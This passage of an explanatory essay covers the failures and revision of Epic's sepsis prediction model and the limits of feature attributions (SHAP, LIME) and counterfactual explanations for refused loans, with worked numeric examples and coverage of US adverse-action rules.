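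Even so, a clinician could have spotted the danger in a list of the 50 inputs. The weight on antibiotics would have looked reasonable, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so the clinician would have had to ask when each entry appears in the record and who causes it to appear. A list could not have shown how much of the model's accuracy depended on such entries. Removing antibiotics alone might not have fixed the problem, because a doctor who suspects sepsis also orders tests, whose results enter the record too. When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the first blood culture or lactate order, the AUC was 0.49, lower than the 0.55 they found before the first order for antibiotics or fluids.

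Feature attributions could have helped doctors interpret alerts. If an alert had shown that most of its score came from an antibiotic order, the doctor who placed the order would have known that the alert reflected her own suspicion. But attributions shown with alerts would not have helped the two-thirds of sepsis patients whom the model missed, because no alert appeared for them.

The first version was also an interpretable kind of model, a logistic regression fitted in a way that discourages large weights. As with COMPAS, outsiders had trouble scrutinizing it because the company owned the formula.

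### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The new model is an ensemble of boosted trees with 66 features, which is much harder to interpret than a weighted sum.

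The new version is also more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the old version again did worse. Because Epic changed the target, inputs, training data and type of model together, the comparison cannot show which change helped most.

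In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi reported an AUC of 0.90 for the new version in one hospital's emergency department, against 0.77 for the old. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 for the new version across 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts health system. The AUC did not fall when they used only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. The new version, whose inputs include medications, procedures and nurses' assessments, may therefore still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

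The results of outcome tests also depend heavily on how researchers set them up. For the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three official definitions of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 hospital stays to test a version of the model that had not been trained locally. Using each patient's highest score, the researchers found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. They then checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, which is closer to how hospital staff experience the alerts, as a series of interruptions. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

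The definition of sepsis used to train the new version is also a problem, because it counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspects sepsis and the patient is never treated, the test records no sepsis and counts a low score as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper. They add that alerts may have prompted some of the orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably at their sites.

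### Finding the cause of a bad result

A more basic weakness of outcome tests is that a bad result does not identify its cause. An AUC of 0.63 could come from a leaking input, poor labels, an unfamiliar population or several of these at once. Wong and colleagues (2026) list all three as possible reasons for the first version's poor performance and do not choose between them. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly write that without the training data, the target and the method, outsiders can only guess why an algorithm treats groups differently.

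Repairing a model therefore requires some inspection, but it doesn't have to start with the weights. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause by knowing the target and comparing the score with both cost and illness. Kamran and colleagues narrowed down the cause of the sepsis model's weakness by changing the cut-off time. Epic's engineers may well have looked at individual weights when they reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. Outsiders could have learned much of what they needed from an honest description of the target and a dated list of inputs, which a company could supply for a model of any complexity.

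People can also read such a description before a tool is used on any patient, whereas Wong and colleagues published their first test three years after the release. But hospitals can run outcome tests early too. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both tested the second version in silent mode, in which the software calculates scores but hides them from staff. This prevents false alerts from causing harm and keeps alerts from influencing the outcomes.

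The published tests give little evidence of how many patients the first version harmed, or whether it harmed any. If the model misses a case that staff would have missed anyway, it has failed to help, but it does harm if staff relax because no alert has appeared. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients in a trial got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings. The trial predates the second version. The model may do better in emergency departments, where sepsis is often present on arrival, than on the wards.

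The first version remained in use after its faults were published. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations still used it as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version.

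## Whether the reasons given for a refused loan match the model

Unlike the researchers who tested the two hospital tools, a refused loan applicant has no records of other people's outcomes. She has only the reasons that American law requires the lender to give her. When the model is too complicated to read, those reasons often come from a feature attribution method. The lender's analysts can use the same method to look for faults in the model.

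Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. For the applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month and has two missed payments on file, the ensemble estimates a repayment probability of 0.35. The lender approves only applicants above 0.5, so it refuses her.

### Shapley values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction for all applicants, then divides that difference among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory.

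The calculation starts with a quantity v(S). To find it, an analyst holds the features in a set S at the applicant's values, lets the other features vary as they do among other applicants, and averages the model's output. The credit for feature j is then

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when j joins the set. The first bracket is a weight. If the features join one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly those in S join before j.

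Suppose the ensemble uses only income and missed payments, and applicants fall into four groups of equal size. The table gives each group's predicted probability of repayment.

| Monthly income | No missed payments | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 3,000 euros | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The average output over all four groups is 0.70. It is 0.60 among people who earn 3,000 euros and 0.50 among people with two missed payments. Adding income first lowers the output by 0.10, and adding missed payments then lowers it by another 0.25. In the reverse order, missed payments lower it by 0.20 and income by another 0.15. Averaging the two orders gives −0.125 for income and −0.225 for missed payments. These credits add up to −0.35, the difference between her output of 0.35 and the average of 0.70. The lender would list missed payments as the main reason.

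Two features form only four sets, but 20 form more than a million, and credit models can have hundreds of features. Software therefore estimates the values, often from a random sample of sets. In an example from Martens and colleagues, generating a credit explanation twice with different random seeds produces two different lists of important features.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

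The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose that for people with two missed payments, the ensemble's output jumps from 0.35 to 0.65 at an income of 3,200 euros. If the copies' incomes stay within 100 euros of hers, the output never changes, and LIME gives income a weight of zero. If they range up to 1,000 euros either side and all count equally, income gets a weight of about 0.22 per thousand euros. She could not learn from either figure that another 200 euros a month would have got her the loan. LIME also reports how closely the simple model fits the complicated one, but this would not help her spot the problem, because the fit is perfect in the narrower neighbourhood.

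### A postcode that the model never uses

Correlated features create an ambiguity that more computing power cannot remove. Suppose a simpler model uses only income. It gives a score of 0.40 to applicants who earn 3,000 euros and 0.80 to those who earn 5,000, and half the applicants earn each amount. The town has a northern and a southern postcode. Nine in ten lower earners live in the north, and nine in ten higher earners live in the south. The refused applicant earns 3,000 euros and lives in the north.

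To calculate Shapley values, the analyst has to decide what the model would predict if only the applicant's postcode were known. The version often called marginal combines her postcode with incomes drawn from all applicants, which gives 0.60. The conditional version draws incomes only from people in the north, which gives 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44.

| Version | Neither known | Income known | Postcode known | Both known | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
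|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

The conditional version attributes two-fifths of the result to postcode, which the model never uses. If income and postcode matched perfectly, each would get half. An analyst who wants to know whether scores differ between neighbourhoods might find the −0.08 useful, but if a lender gave the applicant postcode as a reason for the refusal, that reason would be false.

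The marginal version gets this case right, but it also tests unrealistic combinations of inputs. Suppose a model uses both income and monthly salary deposits, which are nearly equal for everyone. The method will test combinations such as an income of 3,000 euros with salary deposits of 8,000. No one in the training data has that combination, so the model's output for it is close to arbitrary, like the pneumonia model's heart rate curve in the range where it had no patients. Such outputs still affect the explanation the applicant receives.

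### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models to customers and managers. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

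The researchers then applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, to models trained on two tabular datasets. One covered 4,937 defendants with seven features each, and the other covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, perhaps because it has more features to rank.

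But some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The lender's original formula shows this, although nobody needs an attribution method to read it. The first row of the table gives its weights. The applicant has been in her job for four years. Suppose the average applicant has been in theirs for eight, earns 3,500 euros and has 0.5 missed payments.

| What the method calculates | Income | Missed payments | Years in job |
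|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more unit | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| That effect times her value | +1.5 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Shapley value | −0.25 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Two explanation methods can correctly assign opposite effects to the applicant's four years in her job. One gives +0.4 because her score is that much higher than if she had just started, while the other gives −0.4 because it uses the average of eight years as its baseline. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split. Two methods based on the model's slope agreed closely with each other, as did two that multiply slopes by feature values, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

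A lender could choose an explanation method by first deciding what question it wants to answer. Few practitioners seem to do this. In 86 per cent of responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve disagreements between methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to make explanation methods agree more. This could spare a lender some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests of a model.

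Krishna and colleagues also cite work showing that a lender could make such explanations misleading on purpose.

### Whether a raise would help

If the applicant's explanation lists income as a reason for the refusal, she might conclude that earning more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this conclusion may be no better than a guess.

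The proof covers any method that, like SHAP, is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the credit it would get if its curve were the whole model.

Together these properties determine the credit a feature gets in a GAM, which is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. But the height at one point doesn't determine the slope. Suppose two models use only income and both have an average output of 0.70.

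| Monthly income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 euros | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 euros | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3,500 euros | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Models A and B both give income an attribution of −0.10 for an applicant who earns 3,000 euros. A raise would improve her score under model A and lower it under model B. Anyone could tell the two models apart from their curves, but not from this attribution.

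The theorem extends this to any method that tries to infer the model's local behaviour from the attribution alone. Suppose a person uses attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income. In the worst case, their chance of being right when it rises and their chance of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The result requires that the feature vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the people the method compares her with lie outside the range in question. It also requires a family of possible models flexible enough to behave in one way near her and in almost any way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. Linear formulas aren't, and for them the common methods recover the direction correctly.

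A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for a feature's effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions could show the direction of a feature's effect or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to chance in almost every test. LIME and methods based on slopes sometimes did much better, but often did no better than chance.

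The paper suggests testing the model directly. The lender can raise the applicant's income in small steps and run the model at each step, which would reveal the jump in its output at 3,200 euros. In the paper's example, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. A lender that owns the model can easily do this, but an outsider may not be able to run the model at all.

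The theorem also matters less for some credit models than for neural networks in general. Some lenders constrain their models so that, for example, the predicted probability of repayment never falls as income rises. These lenders already know the direction of a constrained feature's effect, and need attributions only to find out which features count most for a particular applicant.

### When the lender trains the model again

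*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a related problem with ranking features by importance. Suppose two models predict repayment equally well, but one relies mainly on income and the other on salary deposits. No ranking that puts one feature above the other can be faithful to both models, so a ranking can avoid the problem only by leaving the two unordered. The proof, which was checked by computer, applies to any type of model for which such equally good alternatives exist.

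The paper also estimates how unevenly different algorithms can divide credit between two correlated features. For boosted trees, the ratio of the larger credit to the smaller is 1/(1 − ρ²) in the simplest version of the analysis, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature gets about five times as much credit as the other. For the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero, the ratio can be infinite because one feature may get no credit. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

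An explanation of a refused loan can be faithful to the particular model used to make the decision. But if the lender trains a new version next month on nearly the same data, the applicant's main reason for refusal might change from income to salary deposits even though her score stays the same. An analyst who compares the rankings of reasons before and after retraining could mistake this change for a fault.

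### Features that could not have changed the decision

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva argues that Shapley values are the wrong measure of importance even when they are calculated exactly. The argument uses a logical definition of relevance set out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). A rule-based explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. It is irreducible if dropping any value would remove the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible explanation.

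Suppose a lender refuses everyone who is in default, and approves the others only if they earn at least 4,000 euros. An applicant is in default and earns 5,000. Her default alone guarantees the refusal, so by this definition her income is irrelevant. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If half of all applicants are in default and half earn enough, independently of each other, the Shapley values are −0.375 for her default and +0.125 for her income.

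In this example, the default still ranks as the most important feature. But *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero.

An advocate of Shapley values could reasonably reply that the +0.125 is correct for what these values measure. A high income does improve the chances of an applicant about whom nothing else is known, while the logical definition concerns what guarantees this applicant's refusal. The reply does not help a lender that has to give reasons for a particular refusal, because the applicant will probably take a listed reason to be something that affected her own case. The papers also prove that misleading cases exist but do not establish how common they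 are, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to future research.

Stefan Haufe, who works on machine learning for brain data, has objected that a feature can receive a nonzero attribution even when it is unrelated to the target, because the model may need it to correct for noise in another feature. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's salary by taking her monthly deposits and subtracting transfers from her own savings, which are unrelated to repayment. The model's score is 0.1 × (deposits − transfers), with both amounts in thousands of euros, and the average applicant has 4,000 euros of deposits and 1,000 of transfers. For someone with deposits of 5,000 and transfers of 2,000, the Shapley values are +0.10 for deposits and −0.10 for transfers.

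An analyst might think that the model lowers people's scores for moving their savings, and so delete the transfers column. The model would then count moved savings as salary. The analyst would have mistaken a fact about the model for a fact about who repays. The attributions here are perfectly faithful, and an analyst could make the same mistake with a readable model because its formula also has a negative weight on transfers.

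### Testing the tools on credit models

These arguments show how attributions can go wrong, but a lender also needs to know how well they work on credit data. The nonprofit FinRegLab published a study of this in April 2022 and an expanded version in July 2023. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the work.

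The study used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on a limited number of features. They trained two complex models, boosted trees and a larger neural network, on hundreds of features. They then took 3,000 credit card applicants with a predicted default risk above 10 per cent, treated them as refused, and had each tool name four features that drove each refusal.

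Nobody knew which features had actually led the model to refuse a loan, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model would have approved that person, some other feature must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four features, in the refused applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the model would now approve her. With a good explanation tool, the model should approve few of the similar applicants and many of the refused applicants after the changes.

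| Source of the four features | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful features first | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

The four SHAP tools in the table beat random choice in every test on the complex models, while the three LIME tools were only slightly better than random on average. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, as expected of a method that fits a weighted sum.

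Other SHAP tools did worse because they ranked features by the size of their contribution to the score and ignored its sign. If an applicant's long credit history raised her score more than any other feature changed it, such a tool would list that history as a reason for refusing her. With one of these tools, 24 per cent of the neighbours were approved. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the study doesn't establish how much of LIME's poor result comes from LIME itself.

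The neighbour test has a weakness too, because it can pass a tool that names the wrong feature. Suppose a tool names postcode when the model uses only income. People with the same postcode tend to have similar incomes, so the model refuses most of them as well, and the tool passes. Changing the features exposes the mistake, because a new postcode with the same income doesn't change the model's prediction. The better SHAP tools passed a strict form of this feature-changing test on the complex models. Changing the features they named always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the four features most closely correlated with them.

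Blattner and Spiess provide the best evidence in favour of attributions for refused loans. They asked whether the named features matter more than others, so their finding does not contradict that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who asked whether an attribution reveals which way an output will move. But four features account for only part of a complex model's decision, and changing the four named by the best tool would have reversed only 15 per cent of the refusals.

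Good tools also give different reasons. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features for the same applicant. Blattner and Spiess report that much of the disagreement disappears when they group related features, such as different measures of late payment. Grouping by type of information raises the overlap to 2.3. Grouping by type of loan raises it to 3.1, but with only four such groups, even the LIME tools agree on 2.4. The reasons also depend on the model. When the same SHAP tool was applied to the boosted trees and the large neural network, only 30 per cent of the features it named were the same.

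### Finding disparities and reducing them

Blattner and Spiess also tested whether the tools could identify the features behind differences in predicted default between minority and other applicants. The data did not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated which applicants belonged to a minority. The better tools considered both how strongly a feature is correlated with minority status and how much the model relies on it. When the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of the features these tools identified, the disparities shrank considerably. Tools that used only the correlation did badly, since a feature can be strongly correlated with minority status but hardly affect the prediction.

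Lenders have traditionally responded to such a list by dropping the worst features. In this study, doing so did not significantly reduce the disparities and made the predictions much less accurate. The disparities probably persisted because, with hundreds of correlated features, the retrained model can recover most of the lost information from the ones that remain. Dropping the asthma column from the pneumonia data was risky for the same reason.

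Automated methods, which make reducing disparities a goal of training, did better. For example, some penalise a model when a second model can predict an applicant's group from the first model's scores. These methods produced a range of models with smaller disparities and little loss of accuracy, and they didn't need a list of the features responsible for the disparities. Some lenders avoid them because they fear that using group membership in training would itself count as discrimination.

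The complex models also had smaller disparities than most of the simple ones, and were more accurate. This doesn't show that readable models are worse, because the simple models had far fewer features, and the comparison can't separate the effect of complexity from that of the extra data. The comparison also did not include a GAM.

### Faults that a lender's analysts could find

In these tests, the researchers never planted a design fault in a model to see whether analysts would notice it. The credit bureau also required them to hide many feature names from the companies, so the companies could make less use of their knowledge of lending. The tests support only the conclusion that a well-chosen tool can identify features a credit model relies on. An analyst can use such a tool to find a fault that makes the model rely on something it obviously should not.

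Target leakage is the clearest case of a fault that attributions can reveal. Suppose a lender's old records include a column for contact with a debt collector, which staff filled in only after a borrower had stopped paying. The model will rely heavily on that column, and almost any attribution method will rank it near the top. An analyst who knows when staff fill it in will see the problem. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, accept this use of attributions, although they criticise the field's dependence on them. Their example is a column of row numbers that drives the predictions. They also warn that trivial changes in how a feature is recorded, such as replacing exact incomes with income bands, can alter attributions drastically, so an analyst shouldn't read much into small differences.

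Shapley values can also reveal badly coded missing data. With the lender's formula, storing a blank income as zero would change the applicant's Shapley value for income from −0.25 to −1.75. One such value could belong to a person with no income, but a cluster of them among applicants with steady jobs would give an analyst a reason to check the database.

Attributions can also help when the population changes. After applying a model to data from a different period, Blattner and Spiess found that some tools could account for a significant part of the change in its predictions. An analyst can use this to decide which features to investigate, but needs repayment records to find out whether the new predictions are wrong.

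Biased labels are much harder to find. Blattner and Spiess describe advocacy groups' argument that lenders have charged minority borrowers unfairly high prices, which made them more likely to default. A model trained on those defaults will overestimate the risk of lending to similar people at a fair price. Its attributions might be highest for existing debt and past late payments, which are sensible reasons to expect a default. They would not show that the lenders' own prices had caused some of the defaults.

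The attributions explain the score and not the cut-off, so a badly chosen threshold does not show up in them. The refused applicant scored 0.35. If the lender approved everyone above 0.3, she would have got the loan, but her attributions would still be −0.125 for income and −0.225 for missed payments.

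## What a refused loan applicant is told and can change

A lender's analysts can run the model freely, but a refused applicant can't, and doesn't even have an online calculator like the one Sarah Meredith used for the liver score. The applicant may want to know whether the lender made a mistake and what would get her the loan next time. A counterfactual explanation shows how much each feature would have to change for her to get the loan, which a feature attribution leaves out.

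### Finding the nearest approval

The usual starting point is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 a year that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The lender does not have to describe how the model works, and the applicant can use the statement to understand the decision, contest it or change his circumstances.

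Software finds such statements by searching. It starts with the applicant's data x and looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The software raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

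d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between an applicant's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it lets a feature that varies widely move further at the same cost. The sum also favours changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

For the lender's original formula, a person can do the search by hand:

z = −1 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

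The applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has two missed payments and has been in her job for four years, so her z is −0.7. She needs a z above 0 to get the loan. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 1,000 euros for income and four years for time in the job. If most applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for missed payments is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so suppose the lender uses a value of 1 instead.

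| Single change | Amount needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed payments | 1 fewer | 1.0 |
| Higher monthly income | just over 1,400 euros more | 1.4 |
| Longer in the job | just over 7 years more | 1.75 |

The lender would tell her that one missed payment instead of two would have got her the loan. Another lender, whose applicants' incomes vary twice as much, would calculate a distance of 0.7 for the same raise and tell her to earn more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the spread of other applicants' incomes has little to do with how hard it is for her to get a raise.

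*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) restricts the search to changes a person could make. It defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control. For a weighted sum like the lender's, the paper's software either finds the easiest permitted change or proves that there isn't one. Without such a proof, a lender whose search fails can't tell whether the applicant has no way to get approval or the search missed one.

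### Changes the applicant cannot make

The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but she can dispute it if the record is wrong, or wait until it no longer counts, because the lender considers only the past year. If the lender counted every missed payment of her adult life, waiting wouldn't help.

Ustun and colleagues found this problem in models fitted to data on 30,000 credit card holders. They trained nine logistic regressions, varying only how strongly training pushed weights towards zero, and all nine were about equally accurate. When the push was weak, everyone who was refused had some way to get approved. A stronger push made the models drop features that people could change, which left some people with no way to get approved. Those who still had a way needed to make larger changes. The median person among them had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under the weakest push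 and by 39 under the strongest.

The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults. All nine models were readable, so a reader might have questioned that feature, but finding out how many people it excluded required running a search for each refused person.

Unrepresentative training data can also make approval harder to get. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and a second on the same data without anyone under 35. They set both to approve a tenth of people. To be approved, the median young adult needed to move a feature by at least 14 percentiles under the model trained on all ages, and by at least 66 under the other. A young applicant who received only her own explanation could not have known that the missing data had made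 approval so much harder.

Some advice is possible to follow but useless to the applicant. One woman in a German credit dataset had asked for $7,432 over 36 months. The changes that would have got her loan approved included borrowing $912 over seven months and getting a telephone.

### Changes that affect other features

A counterfactual usually assumes that everything else stays the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can make advice too demanding. Their imaginary lender approves anyone for whom

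salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a lender counts each dollar of an applicant's balance as five dollars of salary, and an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The usual search would give her two options, earning $100,000 or saving another $5,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to her balance. Together these close the gap, so she qualifies with a $10,000 raise instead of a $25,000 one.

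The assumption can also produce advice that fails. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person who changes jobs for better pay loses her years in the old job. Suppose the applicant with two missed payments moves to a job that pays just over 1,400 euros a month more. Her z rises only to −0.4, because her years in the job drop to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she instead stays in her job without a raise and pays on time for a year, both missed payments drop out of the count. Her z then rises to 1.0, and her estimated chance of repaying to 73 per cent.

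Karimi and colleagues tested their method on 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks in the German data. Advice that ignored cause and effect required 39 per cent more effort on average with a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. Under that advice, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, but with causes taken into account he could have applied the next year for a loan $800 smaller. The new method was bound to do at least as well in this comparison, because it chooses the action that takes the least effort under the same causal assumptions that the researchers used to measure effort. They also estimated the causal links themselves, by fitting regressions to the data.

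A real lender rarely knows how its applicants' circumstances affect one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. Wachter and colleagues leave causes out deliberately, partly because such models are so hard to build. They also want applicants to be able to check their files for mistakes. An applicant doing this can reasonably treat each entry separately, because a clerk who mistypes her income does not change her years in the job. The counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues propose are therefore better suited to finding errors in the data than to planning what to change over the next year.

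### Advice that expires

Lenders retrain their models regularly, so a model may change during the months an applicant needs to follow the lender's advice. Suppose six months after the refusal, one of her missed payments has dropped out of the count, as the explanation required. Her z under the old formula would be 0.15. But the lender has refitted the formula after a rise in defaults, and it now starts from −1.2 instead of −1, so her z is −0.05 and the lender refuses her again.

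According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan whatever the new model predicts. This would protect her from a change in the model that she could not foresee. It could also hurt her if the new model is right, because she might take on a debt she is now more likely to default on.

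Even a stable model can penalise someone for taking advice too far. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who waits to build a longer record could reach five years and lose that advantage.

### Approval without a better chance of repayment

An applicant can also gain approval without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the lender estimates income from bank deposits. A relative could deposit a little over 1,400 euros a month in the applicant's account, and she could hand it back in cash. The lender would approve her, but if its original estimate was right, she would still have only a one-in-three chance of repaying. Getting a telephone, the recommendation from the German model, probably does as little for a borrower's finances.

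Advice of this kind gets the applicant the loan, so it would pass a test that counts only reversed decisions. Ustun and colleagues propose a check that a lender could run in advance. It would compare the easiest route to approval through features that affect repayment, such as income, with the easiest route that also allows easily manipulated features, such as social media presence. A large difference would mean that the model rewards manipulation.

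### The lender's choice of advice

The lender decides which counterfactual the applicant sees, and its interests may differ from hers. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a careful borrower who wants only a cheap loan. The lender could tell her how to qualify for an expensive one, and she might never learn that a different change would have got her a better rate. A lender can also leave out of the explanation features she must keep as they are, so she might change jobs without knowing this counts against her.

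Several explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would give a refused applicant more choice. But each answer reveals a little more of the model, and a competitor with enough answers could rebuild it. Barocas and colleagues therefore expect firms to resist. They argue that lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

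### Reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision, but not counterfactuals. In practice, lenders give no more than four reasons. Under the official commentary on the regulation, they can choose these by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, though Barocas and colleagues say firms may not use either method.

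The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose, as before, that the average applicant earns 3,500 euros, with 0.5 missed payments and eight years in the job. Applicants who only just passed earn 3,200 euros on average, with 0.75 missed payments and one year in the job. The table shows how many points of z the refused applicant loses or gains compared with each group's average.

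| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Years in job | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Income | −0.25 | −0.1 |

Length of employment is the second most important reason for refusing her under one method, but counts in her favour under the other. Both sets of figures are correct. The middle column shows the Shapley values from the lender's original formula.

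The notice can also be vague. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short or how much longer would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, twice explained how these duties apply to machine learning. The CFPB's position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was that a lender using a complex algorithm must give reasons even if it does not understand its model well enough to explain the decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a standard form. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law.

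The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal has limited legal effect because circulars never bound lenders. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and the commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender used. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), consumer lawyers can still draw on the withdrawn circulars in court. Lenders may expect less pressure from the CFPB to follow them.

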